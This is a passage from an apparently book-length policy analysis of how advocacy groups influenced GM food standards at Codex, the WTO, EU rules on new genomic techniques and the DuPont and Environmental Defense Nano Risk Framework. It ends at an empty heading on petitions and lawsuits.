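Farmers in the United States began growing genetically modified (GM) soya and maize on a large scale in 1996, and the harvest soon reached countries that had no rules for it. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA covered research, not food. In Europe, a company needed official approval before it could sell a GM food. In the United States, it held voluntary talks with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and then decided for itself whether the product was safe. Any country that turned away American maize could expect a trade dispute, and the standards most likely to matter in that dispute came from Codex, an obscure UN body whose meetings consumer groups could attend.

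### Codex and its place in trade law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards for two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). *The Codex Alimentarius and Environment-related Food Safety* (Thomas 2004) puts its joint budget at only about $2.5 million a year. This is enough because member countries host and pay for its twenty or so committees. Canada hosts the committee on labelling, for example, and Japan hosted the task force on GM food. Governments make the decisions, nearly always by consensus. Observers can speak and circulate papers but cannot vote. *To Eat ... or Not to Eat?* (Bereano and Peacock 2004) counts a handful of civil society organisations and more than 100 industry groups among the observers.

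Codex standards are voluntary, and few people outside food ministries paid attention to them before the WTO opened in 1995. One of the WTO's founding agreements, on health measures that restrict trade, names Codex as the reference point for food safety. If a country's import rules conform to a Codex text, the WTO presumes they are lawful. A country may set stricter rules, but Thomas notes that it must then show that it needs them to protect public health and used scientific methods to arrive at them. A Codex standard decided the sardine dispute of 2002.

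A Codex text could therefore hurt consumer groups as easily as help them. In 1995 the Commission approved residue limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, although the EU had banned the hormones, and the EU later lost a WTO case over its ban. A weak text on GM food would have given exporters a similar advantage. Even a group that expected little from Codex had a reason to attend, if only to prevent such a text.

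Consumers International, a federation of more than 250 consumer organisations, saw an opportunity as well as a danger in Codex, and sent Jean Halloran to the task force's first session, near Tokyo in March 2000. She told The Japan Times that a country following a Codex standard would be safe from a WTO challenge, whereas without a standard countries could challenge each other on anything. This slightly overstated the protection, since the law creates a presumption rather than immunity, but she had identified the main benefit of a standard. "We are not opposed to GM foods as a category," she said. Her group wanted approval before sale and a way of tracing GM foods through the supply chain. It opposed the concept of "substantial equivalence", under which regulators compare a GM food with its conventional version. Because she stated these positions before anyone had drafted the text, they are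 a good measure of the result.

### The task force, 2000 to 2003

The task force had four years. Its Japanese chairman, Yoshikura, later compiled the official reports clause by clause, with his own commentary, in *Debate on Foods Derived from Biotechnology in Codex Alimentarius*. According to Yoshikura, governments disagreed about the task force's remit from the start, and some thought that consumers' concerns might fall outside the Commission's mandate. At the first session, the members left several of the most contentious subjects to others. Labelling stayed with the committee in Canada, and precaution went to the committee on general principles. Environmental risk went to the Cartagena Protocol, a new treaty on trade in living modified organisms, which ended Halloran's hope for strict environmental standards as well.

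Consumer groups did get the best-known provision of the final text, the requirement for a safety assessment before sale. *CU Hails UN Standards on Genetically Engineered Food* (Consumers Union, 2003) presented it as legal backing for Europe's rules. But the members had put pre-market assessment on their work programme at the first session, and the sentence requiring it was already in the first draft. Later sessions changed only the description of the data. Consumers Union expected 35 countries with half the world's population, including China, India and Japan, to require such assessments by 2004. With that many governments in favour, the clause would almost certainly have survived without the observers. It also fell short of Halloran's request for approval, because the text only lists conditions for marketing approval among the measures a government may use.

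The argument over substantial equivalence had started before the task force met. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had proposed the concept in 1993 as a basis for comparing modified foods with conventional ones. But in some official documents, the concept meant that a food matching its conventional version needed no more tests. In 1999 Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked the concept in the journal *Nature* as "a commercial and political judgment masquerading as if it were scientific". Mayer ran GeneWatch UK, a campaign group.

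The task force asked a panel of FAO and WHO experts whether there was a better approach. The panel acknowledged the criticism but attributed it partly to critics mistaking the comparison for the end of a safety assessment, when the panel saw it as the start. The task force adopted that position. Its guideline describes substantial equivalence as a starting point and "not a safety assessment in itself", but also as the most appropriate strategy available. Consumers International had lost its argument against the concept but gained a limit on how regulators could use it. The *Nature* article probably influenced this outcome more than any speech in the meeting room, since Yoshikura quotes it at length as a typical reaction to the old wording.

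Delegations also disagreed about what regulators should compare a GM food with. Some saw no scientific reason why a GM crop that people had eaten safely for years could not serve as the baseline for the next one. Others replied that consumers' confidence depended on a comparison with unmodified food. The baseline could otherwise have moved a little with each generation of crops. The task force settled on a footnote ruling out GM baselines "for the foreseeable future", but refused to write "non-genetically modified" into the definition.

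Two narrower clauses went beyond American practice. One discourages moving genes from common allergens, such as peanuts, into other foods unless the developer can show that the gene does not produce an allergen. The FDA would have allowed such foods with a label. The other advises against leaving genes in food if they make bacteria resistant to antibiotics that doctors use. Developers had used these genes as markers to identify plant cells that had taken up new DNA. Michael Hansen, a Consumers Union scientist who represented Consumers International, praised both clauses but did not claim to have drafted them. The EU was already phasing out resistance markers, and an expert panel had reviewed allergy testing in January 2001, so the observers again had influential support.

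### The footnote on product tracing

The longest argument was about product tracing, which means keeping records that let someone follow a food or ingredient through the supply chain. The first draft had one sentence on the subject, in the square brackets Codex uses for disputed wording, and France wrote a paper to explain it.

France proposed tracing to withdraw harmful products, monitor long-term effects on health, check labels, and keep specific products identifiable. Farmers, processors and distributors would pass on documents stating any GM content and keep a register of what they bought and sold. The United States replied that it could support only what it called traceback, the recall of food for public health reasons. It argued that a general scheme would be expensive, unnecessary for foods that had passed a safety assessment, and especially burdensome for developing countries.

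UN News' *UN agencies report progress in work on worldwide standards for biotech foods* describes the second session, in March 2001. Officials from 35 countries attended, along with representatives of 24 non-governmental organisations, including industry groups, Consumers International and Greenpeace. Tracing was the only point on which they could not reach consensus. A working group suggested deleting the sentence on tracing, France objected, and many delegations insisted on keeping it in brackets. At the third session, in Yokohama a year later, Spain proposed a new version on behalf of the EU. The United States wanted the paragraph removed, and Brazil, Thailand and Indonesia opposed anything mandatory. Consumer and environmental observers called tracing a key safety measure, while industry observers said that companies already did it and that it was not specific to GM food.

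The compromise lists tracing among the tools that governments may need, either to withdraw a food once someone has identified a health risk or to support monitoring after sale. The main text keeps only these two of France's four purposes and drops the word "traceability". A footnote recognises that tracing has "other applications", as long as these comply with WTO agreements. "We spent over a day arguing about that footnote," Hansen recalled.

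The main text is therefore fairly close to what the United States said in 2001 it could accept, and the footnote lets the EU defend its broader system but does not endorse that system. The consumer observers supported the EU's version, which was not adopted. They may have made some delegations more determined, but the EU was already preparing its own tracing law and would have fought for a similar footnote anyway.

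Consumer groups also lost on points that they did not publicize. An early draft called for regular review of approvals, but the United States doubted that this was practical, and the final text requires review only "when necessary". Several governments wanted to name consumer choice, ethics and the environment as legitimate grounds for decisions, but the task force instead referred readers to Codex's general rules. The general principles committee ended its own long debate in 2003 by describing precaution as an inherent element of risk analysis, which exporters could accept because it gave nobody a new right to block imports.

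### How much the observers changed

The Commission adopted the texts on 1 July 2003. Julian Edwards, the head of Consumers International, called them "a tremendous victory for consumers". Yoshikura credits the goodwill of the delegations and the advice of the expert panels. In his compilation, most amendments to the general principles with a named source came from governments. Thailand's delegation, for example, feared that regulators would neglect testing before sale and rely on monitoring afterwards, and won a change to the wording. Observers appear mostly in groups, with consumer organisations supporting the EU's position and industry associations the American one.

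Yoshikura's compilation probably understates what Hansen and his colleagues did, because official reports would not record them persuading friendly delegates in private. Still, each major gain matches what the EU or a majority of governments already wanted. Without the observers, the text would most likely have been similar, though perhaps a little weaker on allergens and antibiotic resistance, where specialist knowledge mattered most.

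Taking part in Codex doesn't seem to have made consumer groups less critical of it. For the same July meeting, the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Joint FAO/WHO Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius* (2003) collected written comments in which Consumers International complained that industry influence was growing, that consumers were weakly represented, and that consumer observers were already stretched too thin to follow all the important subjects. Taking part puts a real strain on an organization, and a federation with 250 member groups was better able to bear it than most.

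The Codex texts had no visible effect on law in the United States, which grew the most GM crops. In June 2003, weeks before the vote, an FDA official told Congress that the agency was withdrawing a proposal to make companies notify it before selling a GM food. Hansen commended the American government for supporting the Codex standard and urged it to follow the standard at home, but it kept its voluntary system. The United States could easily support the standard because doing so did not change its own companies' obligations.

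Exporters also used the task force. When it resumed in 2005, the United States asked for a guideline on shipments containing traces of GM crops that the importing country had not approved, which had already led to expensive recalls. The EU was more interested in sharing data. The guideline lets importers use a shorter safety assessment for such traces. It covers only crops that at least one country has authorised, and each government sets its own acceptable level. In return, members must publish their safety assessments in an FAO database and say where to find detection methods. A consumer group that left after the 2003 victory would have had no part in this negotiation.

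### Nearly twenty years on labels

The same observers, with many of the same allies, made almost no progress on labelling. The committee in Canada considered two options. The first would require a label on every GM food. The second, which the exporting countries favoured, would require one only if the food's composition, nutrition or intended use had changed. Consumer organisations, the EU, Japan and Brazil wanted mandatory labels, according to Bereano and Peacock. The American delegation argued that labels would mislead shoppers by suggesting a difference where there was none.

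GMWatch's *Consumer advocates urge Codex to accept labeling of GM foods* reproduces a May 2004 statement in which Edwards accused the committee of ten years of procrastination. He argued that the committee was making itself irrelevant, because the EU and Brazil had already made labels compulsory and would not accept a Codex ruling that outlawed their laws. In February 2011, Yoshikura described a debate that had made almost no progress in nearly twenty years, with delegates keeping their original positions.

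The labeling negotiations ended that July, when the United States dropped its opposition and the Commission adopted a short compilation of existing Codex texts relevant to GM labels. The compilation acknowledges that countries take different approaches and recommends no particular label. It also states that the method of production does not by itself make GM foods different from other foods. Consumers International again announced a victory, saying that countries could now require labels with less fear of a WTO challenge. The practical gain was probably small, because the EU had required labels since 1997 and no country had challenged them at the WTO.

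The two negotiations went so differently mainly because of what each side stood to lose if they failed. On safety assessment, exporters wanted an international benchmark based on science and importers wanted legal cover, so both needed a text, and they had a deadline. On labelling, exporters were better off with no text. Under a consensus rule, they had little reason to settle, however good the observers' arguments were.

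American labels came by another route. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring them, and food companies, facing the prospect of different rules in every state, supported a national law to override it, which Congress passed in 2016. The national law requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients but lets them do so with a code that shoppers scan with a phone. As in Cambridge in the 1970s, companies that had been content with no rule responded to a local one by securing terms they could accept.

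### The WTO case

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU over GM approvals. Hansen expected the Codex documents to provide a legal basis for the EU's rules, and Bereano and Peacock expected the EU to cite them in its defence. The WTO panel reported in September 2006, and the Codex texts had little effect on the outcome.

The complainants challenged the EU's failure to decide on applications, not its requirement for approval. The panel found that the EU had in effect stopped approving GM products between June 1999 and August 2003, causing undue delay. The Codex texts could not justify this delay, because they endorse case-by-case assessment and the EU had stopped finishing its assessments. Nearly all of the delay also came before the Codex Commission adopted the texts. The panel also ruled against bans in six European countries because the bans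 were not based on a proper risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already cleared the banned products, and the Codex guideline emphasises scientific evidence, so it would if anything have counted against the bans.

The panel expressed no view on whether GM foods were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale, so its ruling left the European system intact. The EU had already begun approving products again in May 2004, and its new rules on tracing and labelling took effect that spring. The United States objected strongly to these rules but never filed a case, and the footnote from Yokohama may have been one reason. Bereano and Peacock suggested another at the time, that the EU would probably pay penalties rather than change its rules even if it lost.

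Consumers International was therefore right in 2000 about the law, but the legal defence has hardly ever been used. Its value lies mostly in deterring cases, which is nearly impossible to measure. It may matter more to smaller countries, which are less able than the EU to absorb trade penalties and need a ready-made defence more.

### Supermarkets and the approval freeze

Shoppers, retailers and a few governments had more effect than Codex on what Europeans ate. In 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a cheap, clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. Public opinion then turned against GM food as newspapers and campaign groups took up the subject after the "mad cow disease" crisis. In 1998 the frozen food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products. Within about a year, most of its larger rivals and the British arms of Unilever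 and Nestlé had announced the same change. Shops also stopped selling the purée.

At about the same time, in June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crop or food from October 1998 until May 2004. The WTO panel found this freeze unlawful, but by then the EU had passed the laws that the five governments wanted. The governments had used the delay to get lawful rules, and they suffered little for it at the WTO.

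Buyers' refusals, or the fear of them, also led Monsanto to drop two crops meant for North American farmers, though no regulator had found either unsafe. Around 2000, McDonald's and other large buyers told their suppliers they did not want Monsanto's insect-resistant potatoes, and Monsanto stopped selling them in 2001. In 2004 it shelved a herbicide-resistant wheat because growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

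GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* quotes plaintiffs who credit "opposition from consumers and the market" for the fact that Europe has grown almost no GM crops. They have an interest in saying so, and the governments that blocked approvals and banned cultivation also deserve some of the credit. The two kinds of pressure reinforced each other, since politicians risked little by holding up approvals once supermarkets had given up on the products, and supermarkets had less reason to reconsider while approvals were on hold.

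The boycott largely missed animal feed. Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM, to feed its animals, and shops don't have to label meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on it. Shoppers put pressure on companies over ingredients they could see on a label, not over what animals had eaten. Replacing the GM soya in feed would also be expensive, so most companies kept using it.

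### A walkout in the Netherlands and a refusal over soya

Some advocacy groups declined to take part in talks about GM food, or joined and later left. In 2001 the Dutch government arranged a national public debate called "Eten en Genen" (Food and Genes), under a committee led by the former minister Jan Terlouw. Greenpeace and more than a dozen other environmental and development groups joined but later walked out. They objected that the committee's information was one-sided and that its agenda left out the broader question of whether anyone needed GM food.

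The committee continued without them and reported early in 2002 that the Dutch public would accept GM food under strict conditions, including proven safety and freedom of choice. The walkout damaged the debate's standing, since the most committed critics were missing, but it did not change the conclusion. Staying would probably not have changed much either, because the EU decided on approvals and had frozen them, and a Dutch report could neither lift nor prolong the freeze. The groups gave up a platform but avoided endorsing a finding they disagreed with, which seems reasonable when so little depended on the result.

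The Round Table on Responsible Soy came closer to writing standards. Its members, who included growers, traders, food companies and advocacy groups, agreed on rules for certifying soya. The conservation group WWF helped to start it in the mid-2000s, mainly to slow the clearing of South American forest and savannah. Many other groups, including Friends of the Earth, refused to join. They argued that the label would make vast GM plantations and heavy herbicide use look responsible, and their objections grew when Monsanto became a member.

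WWF had to compromise on GM to take part in the Round Table. In 2004 its Swiss branch and the retailer Coop Switzerland had drawn up criteria for soya that excluded GM beans. The Round Table's standard, approved by its members in 2010, is neutral on GM because most South American growers were already planting GM soya. In exchange WWF got rules on land clearance, working conditions and pesticide use that the growers had accepted. But companies have certified only a very small share of the world's soya under the standard, so the rules, however good, have changed few farms.

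The groups that refused did not stop the scheme, but they did not need it either, because European buyers who wanted non-GM soya could use other certificates based on the earlier Swiss criteria. The biggest change in soya buying at the time came from outside the dispute between the groups that joined and those that refused. In April 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation linking Amazon soya to fast-food chicken in Europe. By July, under pressure from McDonald's and other customers, the main traders in Brazil had agreed to stop buying soya from newly cleared Amazon land. The agreement covered only deforestation, and the traders went on buying GM soya.

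### New genomic techniques, 2018 to 2026

The law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), the European critics' strongest position, has since come to cover somewhat less. New genomic techniques include targeted mutagenesis, which makes small changes at a chosen place in a plant's DNA, and cisgenesis, which adds a gene from a plant with which it could naturally cross. A French farmers' union and several allied groups sued to have plants made with such techniques treated as GMOs, and in 2018 the EU's highest court largely agreed. The groups had won a stricter rule in court than any committee was likely to give them. Plant breeders and many scientists then began to press for a new law.

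The European Commission consulted interested organisations in 2020 and the public in 2022. *New genomic techniques, old divides* (Menary and Fuller, 2024) reports that some organisations considered the latest consultation biased and chose not to take part. In Britain, which ran its own consultation in 2021, some groups complained that the government had ignored what the responses said. Menary and Fuller interviewed 15 experts, nine from organisations that wanted looser rules and five from organisations that wanted to keep the existing ones. Interviewees found the same weaknesses in both consultations and wanted more dialogue. The sample is small, but the legal outcomes were also similar. England relaxed its rules after a consultation that critics had answered, and the EU did the same after one that some critics had refused to answer.

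Six governments (Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia) voted against the EU regulation on new genomic techniques in April 2026, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Parliament approved the regulation on 17 June. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028; until then, the old GMO rules cover plants made with these techniques.

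The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* explains that the law will treat these plants like conventional ones once the authorities have verified that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and stay under the GMO rules, including risk assessment and authorisation. Category 1 foods will carry no GM label, but the seeds will, so that farmers and processors can avoid them.

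Critics did get some concessions. At Parliament's request, category 1 excludes plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two traits that account for nearly all GM crops planted since 1996. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). These concessions came from elected politicians, as did the labelling and tracing laws two decades earlier.

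The Codex texts of 2003 have not helped the critics much here. The task force took its definition of modern biotechnology from the Cartagena Protocol, passing over a separate one by Codex's labelling committee, because it considered consistency with the treaty critically important. The definition covers only techniques that "overcome natural physiological reproductive or recombinant barriers" and that traditional breeders do not use. Supporters of the regulation can argue that a category 1 plant crosses no such barrier, so the Codex call for a safety assessment before sale does not apply to it. Austria disagrees, maintaining that dropping risk assessment for these plants breaches both the protocol and the precautionary principle.

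The campaign group GMWatch argues in *Review 606*, from October 2026, that the industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on older GMOs but has won deregulation for the new ones. Critics have now returned to the courts with two cases, which the EU's courts made public in September 2026, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia brought one, with the support of some 300 organisations, and a German association of organic plant breeders and its allies brought the other. Unless a court intervenes, the first unlabelled category 1 foods could reach European shops in the summer of 2028.

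## Nanotechnology: one environmental group joins DuPont, twenty others refuse

Nanotechnology is making and using materials that are about 100 nanometres or less in at least one dimension, roughly the size of a virus. Products containing them became common while European supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their shelves, and both companies and campaigners had that dispute in mind. The ETC Group, which had campaigned against Monsanto's crops under an earlier name, wanted governments to halt the new materials until somebody had tested them. DuPont, a chemical company that also sold GM seed, wanted to talk to critics sooner this time.

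In 2005 DuPont and Environmental Defense, one of the largest American environmental groups, began writing a safety procedure. Twenty other organisations publicly refused to take part, including the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which had petitioned with Environmental Defense over the NIH guidelines in the 1970s. (Environmental Defense was then called the Environmental Defense Fund, and it went back to that name in 2008.) Both sides dealt with the same materials and, in the United States, the same regulators, so their results are easier to compare than most.

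### Why particle size raised new questions

A familiar substance can behave differently when its particles are small enough. More of its atoms lie on the surface, where chemical reactions happen, and its colour, conductivity or strength may change. The titanium dioxide in sunscreen, for example, is white and opaque as an ordinary powder but transparent at the nanoscale, while still blocking ultraviolet light (Hood 2004, *Nanotechnology*). By 2004 companies were also putting nanoscale materials into tyres, sporting goods and stain-resistant clothing.

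Toxicologists suspected that the same changes could make a harmless substance harmful, and animal experiments gave this some support. At the University of Rochester, Günter Oberdörster found that inhaled nanoparticles built up in the lungs and brains of rats. Chiu-Wing Lam of NASA put carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, into the lungs of mice and found lesions. David Warheit, a DuPont researcher, did a similar experiment on rats, and about 15% of the rats given the highest dose suffocated when clumps of nanotubes blocked their airways. People don't inhale nanotubes this way, so the experiments pointed to a possible hazard but left the risk to workers and customers unknown.

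Chemical law mostly identified substances by name, regardless of particle size, so a company that could lawfully sell titanium dioxide could usually sell a nanoscale version without further tests. The International Center for Technology Assessment (ICTA), a small Washington advocacy group, complains in *Comments on Docket # FDA-2008-N-0416* (2008) that the FDA took this approach to sunscreens in 1999, treating nanoparticles as smaller pieces of the old ingredients. ICTA could quote a European Commission scientific committee, which had reported a unanimous expert opinion that nobody could predict the harmful effects of nanoparticles from the toxicity of the larger material.

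### The call for a moratorium

The ETC Group had been calling for a moratorium since mid-2002. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group's January 2003 report *The Big Down* called for an end to all research on molecular manufacturing (the still hypothetical assembly of products atom by atom), a suspension of commercial production of new nanomaterials, and an international forum for evaluating new technologies. In April, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) called on governments to impose a mandatory moratorium on synthetic nanomaterials, on the ground that companies were making and selling these materials, which were already in sunscreens for infants, without testing their effects on health and the environment.

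ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) also warned scientists that if the industry could not handle simple particles safely, nobody would trust it with the more powerful applications to come.

No government adopted the general moratorium, but Britain came close to adopting it for one use. *Nanotechnology and in Situ Remediation* traces how ETC's campaign reached Prince Charles, who became worried enough to ask the Royal Society to examine the subject. In June 2003 the government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their 2004 report recommended prohibiting the release of free nanoparticles for purposes such as cleaning up polluted ground until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The British government supported this recommendation, according to the EU research project NanoRem. The scientists reached their own conclusions and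 did not endorse a general moratorium, but the study might have come later, or not at all, if nobody had raised concerns.

### Two years inside DuPont

Environmental Defense approached DuPont in 2004. The group usually looks for places where a company's commercial interest overlaps with an environmental aim. In a June 2005 *Wall Street Journal* article, the heads of both organisations recalled that chemists had hailed chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants decades before anyone knew they damaged the ozone layer. The partnership began that September.

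Krabbenborg's *Deliberation on the risks of nanoscale materials* (2020) gives the best account of what followed, drawing on interviews with both project leaders and other DuPont staff. DuPont's scientists doubted at first that an environmental group would know enough, but several months of preliminary meetings changed their minds. The company then let Environmental Defense into its laboratories under a non-disclosure agreement. Small groups from both organizations worked on ecology, workplace safety and human health, sometimes meeting at a DuPont-owned cottage. Environmental Defense insisted on paying its own expenses so that nobody could accuse it of being bought.

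The partners also agreed to leave out complaints about DuPont's testing of other chemicals. A vice-president of Environmental Defense told Krabbenborg that the team debated every point within the framework, but that those complaints would have been "a whole different project". This was a substantial concession. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle government charges that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. The United Steelworkers, which represented some of DuPont's workers, was campaigning on that issue and later signed the letter of refusal.

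The partners published a draft for comment in February 2007. Some commenters said it ignored social questions such as equity and privacy, which the partners left to others. According to *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework* (Goode, 2007), the comments added about 15 pages. The final version came out on 21 June.

### The six steps, applied to iron

The Nano Risk Framework is a procedure for companies that develop or use nanomaterials. One of DuPont's three trials of the framework covered nanoscale iron, which engineers mix into a slurry and pump into contaminated ground, where it breaks down toxic chemicals within days.

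1. **Describe the material and its use.** The iron is useful because its large surface makes it highly reactive. DuPont was considering it for cleaning groundwater.
2. **Profile its life cycle.** The company compiles three profiles, covering the material's properties, its hazards and the ways people or wildlife could be exposed to it, from manufacture to disposal. Iron in groundwater is an awkward case, because users release it on purpose and may never get it back.
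3. **Evaluate the risks.** Where data are missing, the company can use data on similar materials or make "reasonable worst-case" assumptions. DuPont found that it did not know enough about the iron's physical safety, how far the particles would travel underground or what would become of them.
4. **Assess ways to manage the risks.** Protective equipment and closed containers can limit workers' exposure, but they are no help once the particles are in the ground.
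5. **Decide, document and act.** DuPont postponed a pilot test until it had better information.
6. **Review and adapt.** New data, a new use or a larger volume should reopen the decision.

The framework set no limit on acceptable risk and had no inspectors. A company that followed all six steps and recorded its reasons could sell nearly anything. DuPont made the procedure mandatory for its own nanomaterials, but it could drop that rule at any time.

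The iron decision is the best evidence that the framework affected conduct, and Environmental Defense (2007) featured it prominently in the launch announcement. But the Royal Society had advised against this use three years earlier, so a cautious company might have waited anyway, and iron was not one of DuPont's own products. DuPont also tried the framework on a product it did intend to sell, Light Stabilizer 210, a titanium dioxide powder that protects plastics from sunlight, and put it on the market in 2007 with a published risk worksheet. Only 10–20% of the powder consists of nanosized particles, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington.

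### Twenty organisations say no

On 12 April 2007, while the partners were still revising the draft, 20 organisations rejected the framework outright as "fundamentally flawed" in the Civil Society-Labor Coalition's *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007). The signatories included Greenpeace, three branches of Friends of the Earth, the ETC Group, ICTA, the United Steelworkers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions. They said they had not taken part because "even our skeptical participation" would help to legitimise the text as a starting or ending point for policy. They also argued that companies had often used voluntary rules to delay or weaken binding ones.

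In *Labor/environmental coalition rejects nanotechnology treatise*, ICTA lawyer George Kimbrell told Gale that Environmental Defense and DuPont did not represent the other groups. He said the work belonged in a public process run by the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and similar bodies.

The worry about legitimacy was reasonable, and a former employee of the chemical company Evonik shared it. He told Krabbenborg that colleagues elsewhere in the industry would have liked to join the project, but nobody invited them. He saw commenting on the finished document as "a form of legitimizing rather than a genuine opportunity for input", though he thought the partners deserved great credit for what they had written.

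The letter's weakness was that it did not criticize the procedure itself. Technology Law Source, a law firm's blog that had praised the draft, argued in *Environmental Defense not green enough according to new coalition* (2007) that the unions in particular had missed a chance to explain the dangers their members faced. The complaint has some force, since the partners were then adding pages in response to comments. But how much the signatories gave up depended on what they wanted. Gale reports that many of them were calling for a complete moratorium, while others wanted much stricter testing and labelling before sale. A better worksheet would not have helped the groups seeking a moratorium. The groups that wanted stricter tests did lose something, because the choice of tests was still open to argument. SafeNano, a British risk-control site that welcomed the framework, thought it relied too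 heavily on animal tests, for example.

### Environmental Defense's answer

Gwen Ruta, who ran the group's corporate partnerships, said at the launch that Environmental Defense first became interested in nanotechnology because of its promise for energy and the environment. It wanted the industry to get safety right the first time, unlike the makers of asbestos and DDT. According to Technology Law Source's *DuPont and Environmental Defense launch Nano Risk Framework at Woodrow Wilson Center* (2007), she called the framework a "stepping stone" and a challenge to regulators to make their own progress. Fisher agreed that it was no substitute for regulation, and the document included a statement to that effect.

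Environmental Defense also acted on this statement. In summer 2007, EPA proposed to keep treating a nanoscale form of an existing chemical as the same substance. The group attacked the plan in *EPA's Actions on Health Risks of Nanomaterials Called "Too Little, Too Late"*, where its scientist Richard Denison accused the agency of ignoring "the very nano-ness of nanoscale materials". So the partnership did not stop the group from demanding binding rules from government, even though the group had agreed not to raise DuPont's other chemicals within the project.

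The two camps were less divided than the letter suggests. NRDC, which had signed it, belonged to an informal coalition with DuPont, BASF, Environmental Defense and the industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council. The coalition spent about three years urging the federal government to fund more research on nanotechnology's risks. NRDC was evidently willing to work with DuPont to seek public research money, but it would not endorse DuPont's rules.

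### From framework to ISO report

Companies and insurers praised the framework more than they used it. General Electric recommended it, and the start-up Nanostellar announced that it was applying the procedure to its catalysts. In December 2007 Lloyd's of London advised insurers to ask whether the projects they covered had followed it. The Environmental Defense Fund reports all of this, along with thanks from an OECD working party. There is no public count of the companies that adopted the procedure, and endorsing it did not commit anyone to using it. But a later scientific review, *Needs and challenges for assessing the environmental impacts of engineered nanomaterials (ENMs)*, named the framework among the four most suitable tools for a company deciding whether to limit its workers' exposure.

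The framework also entered formal standard-setting when all 21 members of the American advisory group to ISO's nanotechnology committee voted to propose an ISO technical report based on it. The Environmental Defense Fund points out that the motion came from other members of the group, which suggests that the framework had gained support from people who had not written it.

ISO published the result in May 2011 as ISO/TR 13121, *Nanotechnologies — Nanomaterial risk evaluation*. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who had spoken in favour of the framework at its launch, compared the two documents on his blog, 2020 Science. *International Standards Organization guidelines for evaluating nanomaterial risks* (2011) describes the ISO version as shorter and tighter, with a second step that refers only to "material profiles" and covers the life cycle in the accompanying text, but finds that "surprisingly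 little has been changed". The ISO version kept the six steps, including the option of halting a product. An advocacy group had helped to write most of an ISO document without the years of drafting that ISO committees usually require.

The document is a technical report, which limits its value. It gives information and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a company against it, and no law refers to it in the way that EU law refers to harmonised standards. The lack of requirements probably also made the unanimous vote easier to get. The report costs about 200 Swiss francs, while the original was free. ISO still lists the 2011 edition and has marked it for revision.

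### Consumer and environmental groups in the committees

ISO set up its nanotechnology committee in 2005, and the European standards body CEN soon followed. ANEC represented European consumers there, and ECOS represented environmental groups. Both are Brussels organisations that the EU helps to fund so that they can take part in standard-setting. They can comment but not vote. Neither has achieved a result in nanotechnology comparable to ISO/TR 13121.

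One reason is that the committees spent much of their time on vocabulary and measurement, which few advocacy groups have the specialists to follow. The EU tried to remedy this from 2006 to 2009 with NanoCap, a project that trained four environmental groups and five trade unions to discuss nanotechnology with scientists and companies. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* (Krabbenborg, 2015) found that most of the organisations had no particular concern about the subject and joined because they were invited.

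The definition mattered, however. ISO defined the nanoscale as about 1 to 100 nanometres, the range scientists and governments already used. Friends of the Earth wanted regulators to include particles of up to 300 nanometres, because some larger particles share the properties that cause concern. European law later adopted the 100-nanometre limit. A 300-nanometre limit would have brought far more products under later rules, but one more committee member would hardly have been enough to overturn the scientific convention.

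Labelling was the subject closest to consumers' interests. ANEC wanted compulsory labels on products containing nanomaterials, but in 2013 CEN and ISO published a joint technical specification with guidance on voluntary ones. By then the EU had passed laws requiring labels on several kinds of product, so consumer groups had won more from legislators than they could get from the standards committees.

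### Did the voluntary approach delay binding rules?

In January 2008 EPA opened a voluntary programme that asked companies to submit what they knew about their nanomaterials. Its list of *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* has entries from eleven companies and trade associations. DuPont sent the framework's worksheet for Light Stabilizer 210, a 52-page document that was more thorough than what most regulators were getting at the time. But a year after the launch, EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale.

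The coalition's general claim about voluntary schemes therefore held up well. Its fear that the DuPont framework would be used to hold off regulation is harder to support. EPA had started planning its programme in 2005, before the partners had written anything, and would almost certainly have made it voluntary even without them.

EPA made reporting mandatory in 2017, ten years after the letter. Companies had to report once on the nanoscale chemicals they made or processed, including quantities, uses and any information they had on exposure and health effects. The rule did not require new tests, and it exempted small firms. Environmental Defense and its critics had both asked for compulsory reporting, so neither deserves sole credit, and the failure of the voluntary programme probably influenced EPA as much as either did.

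### Petitions and lawsuits

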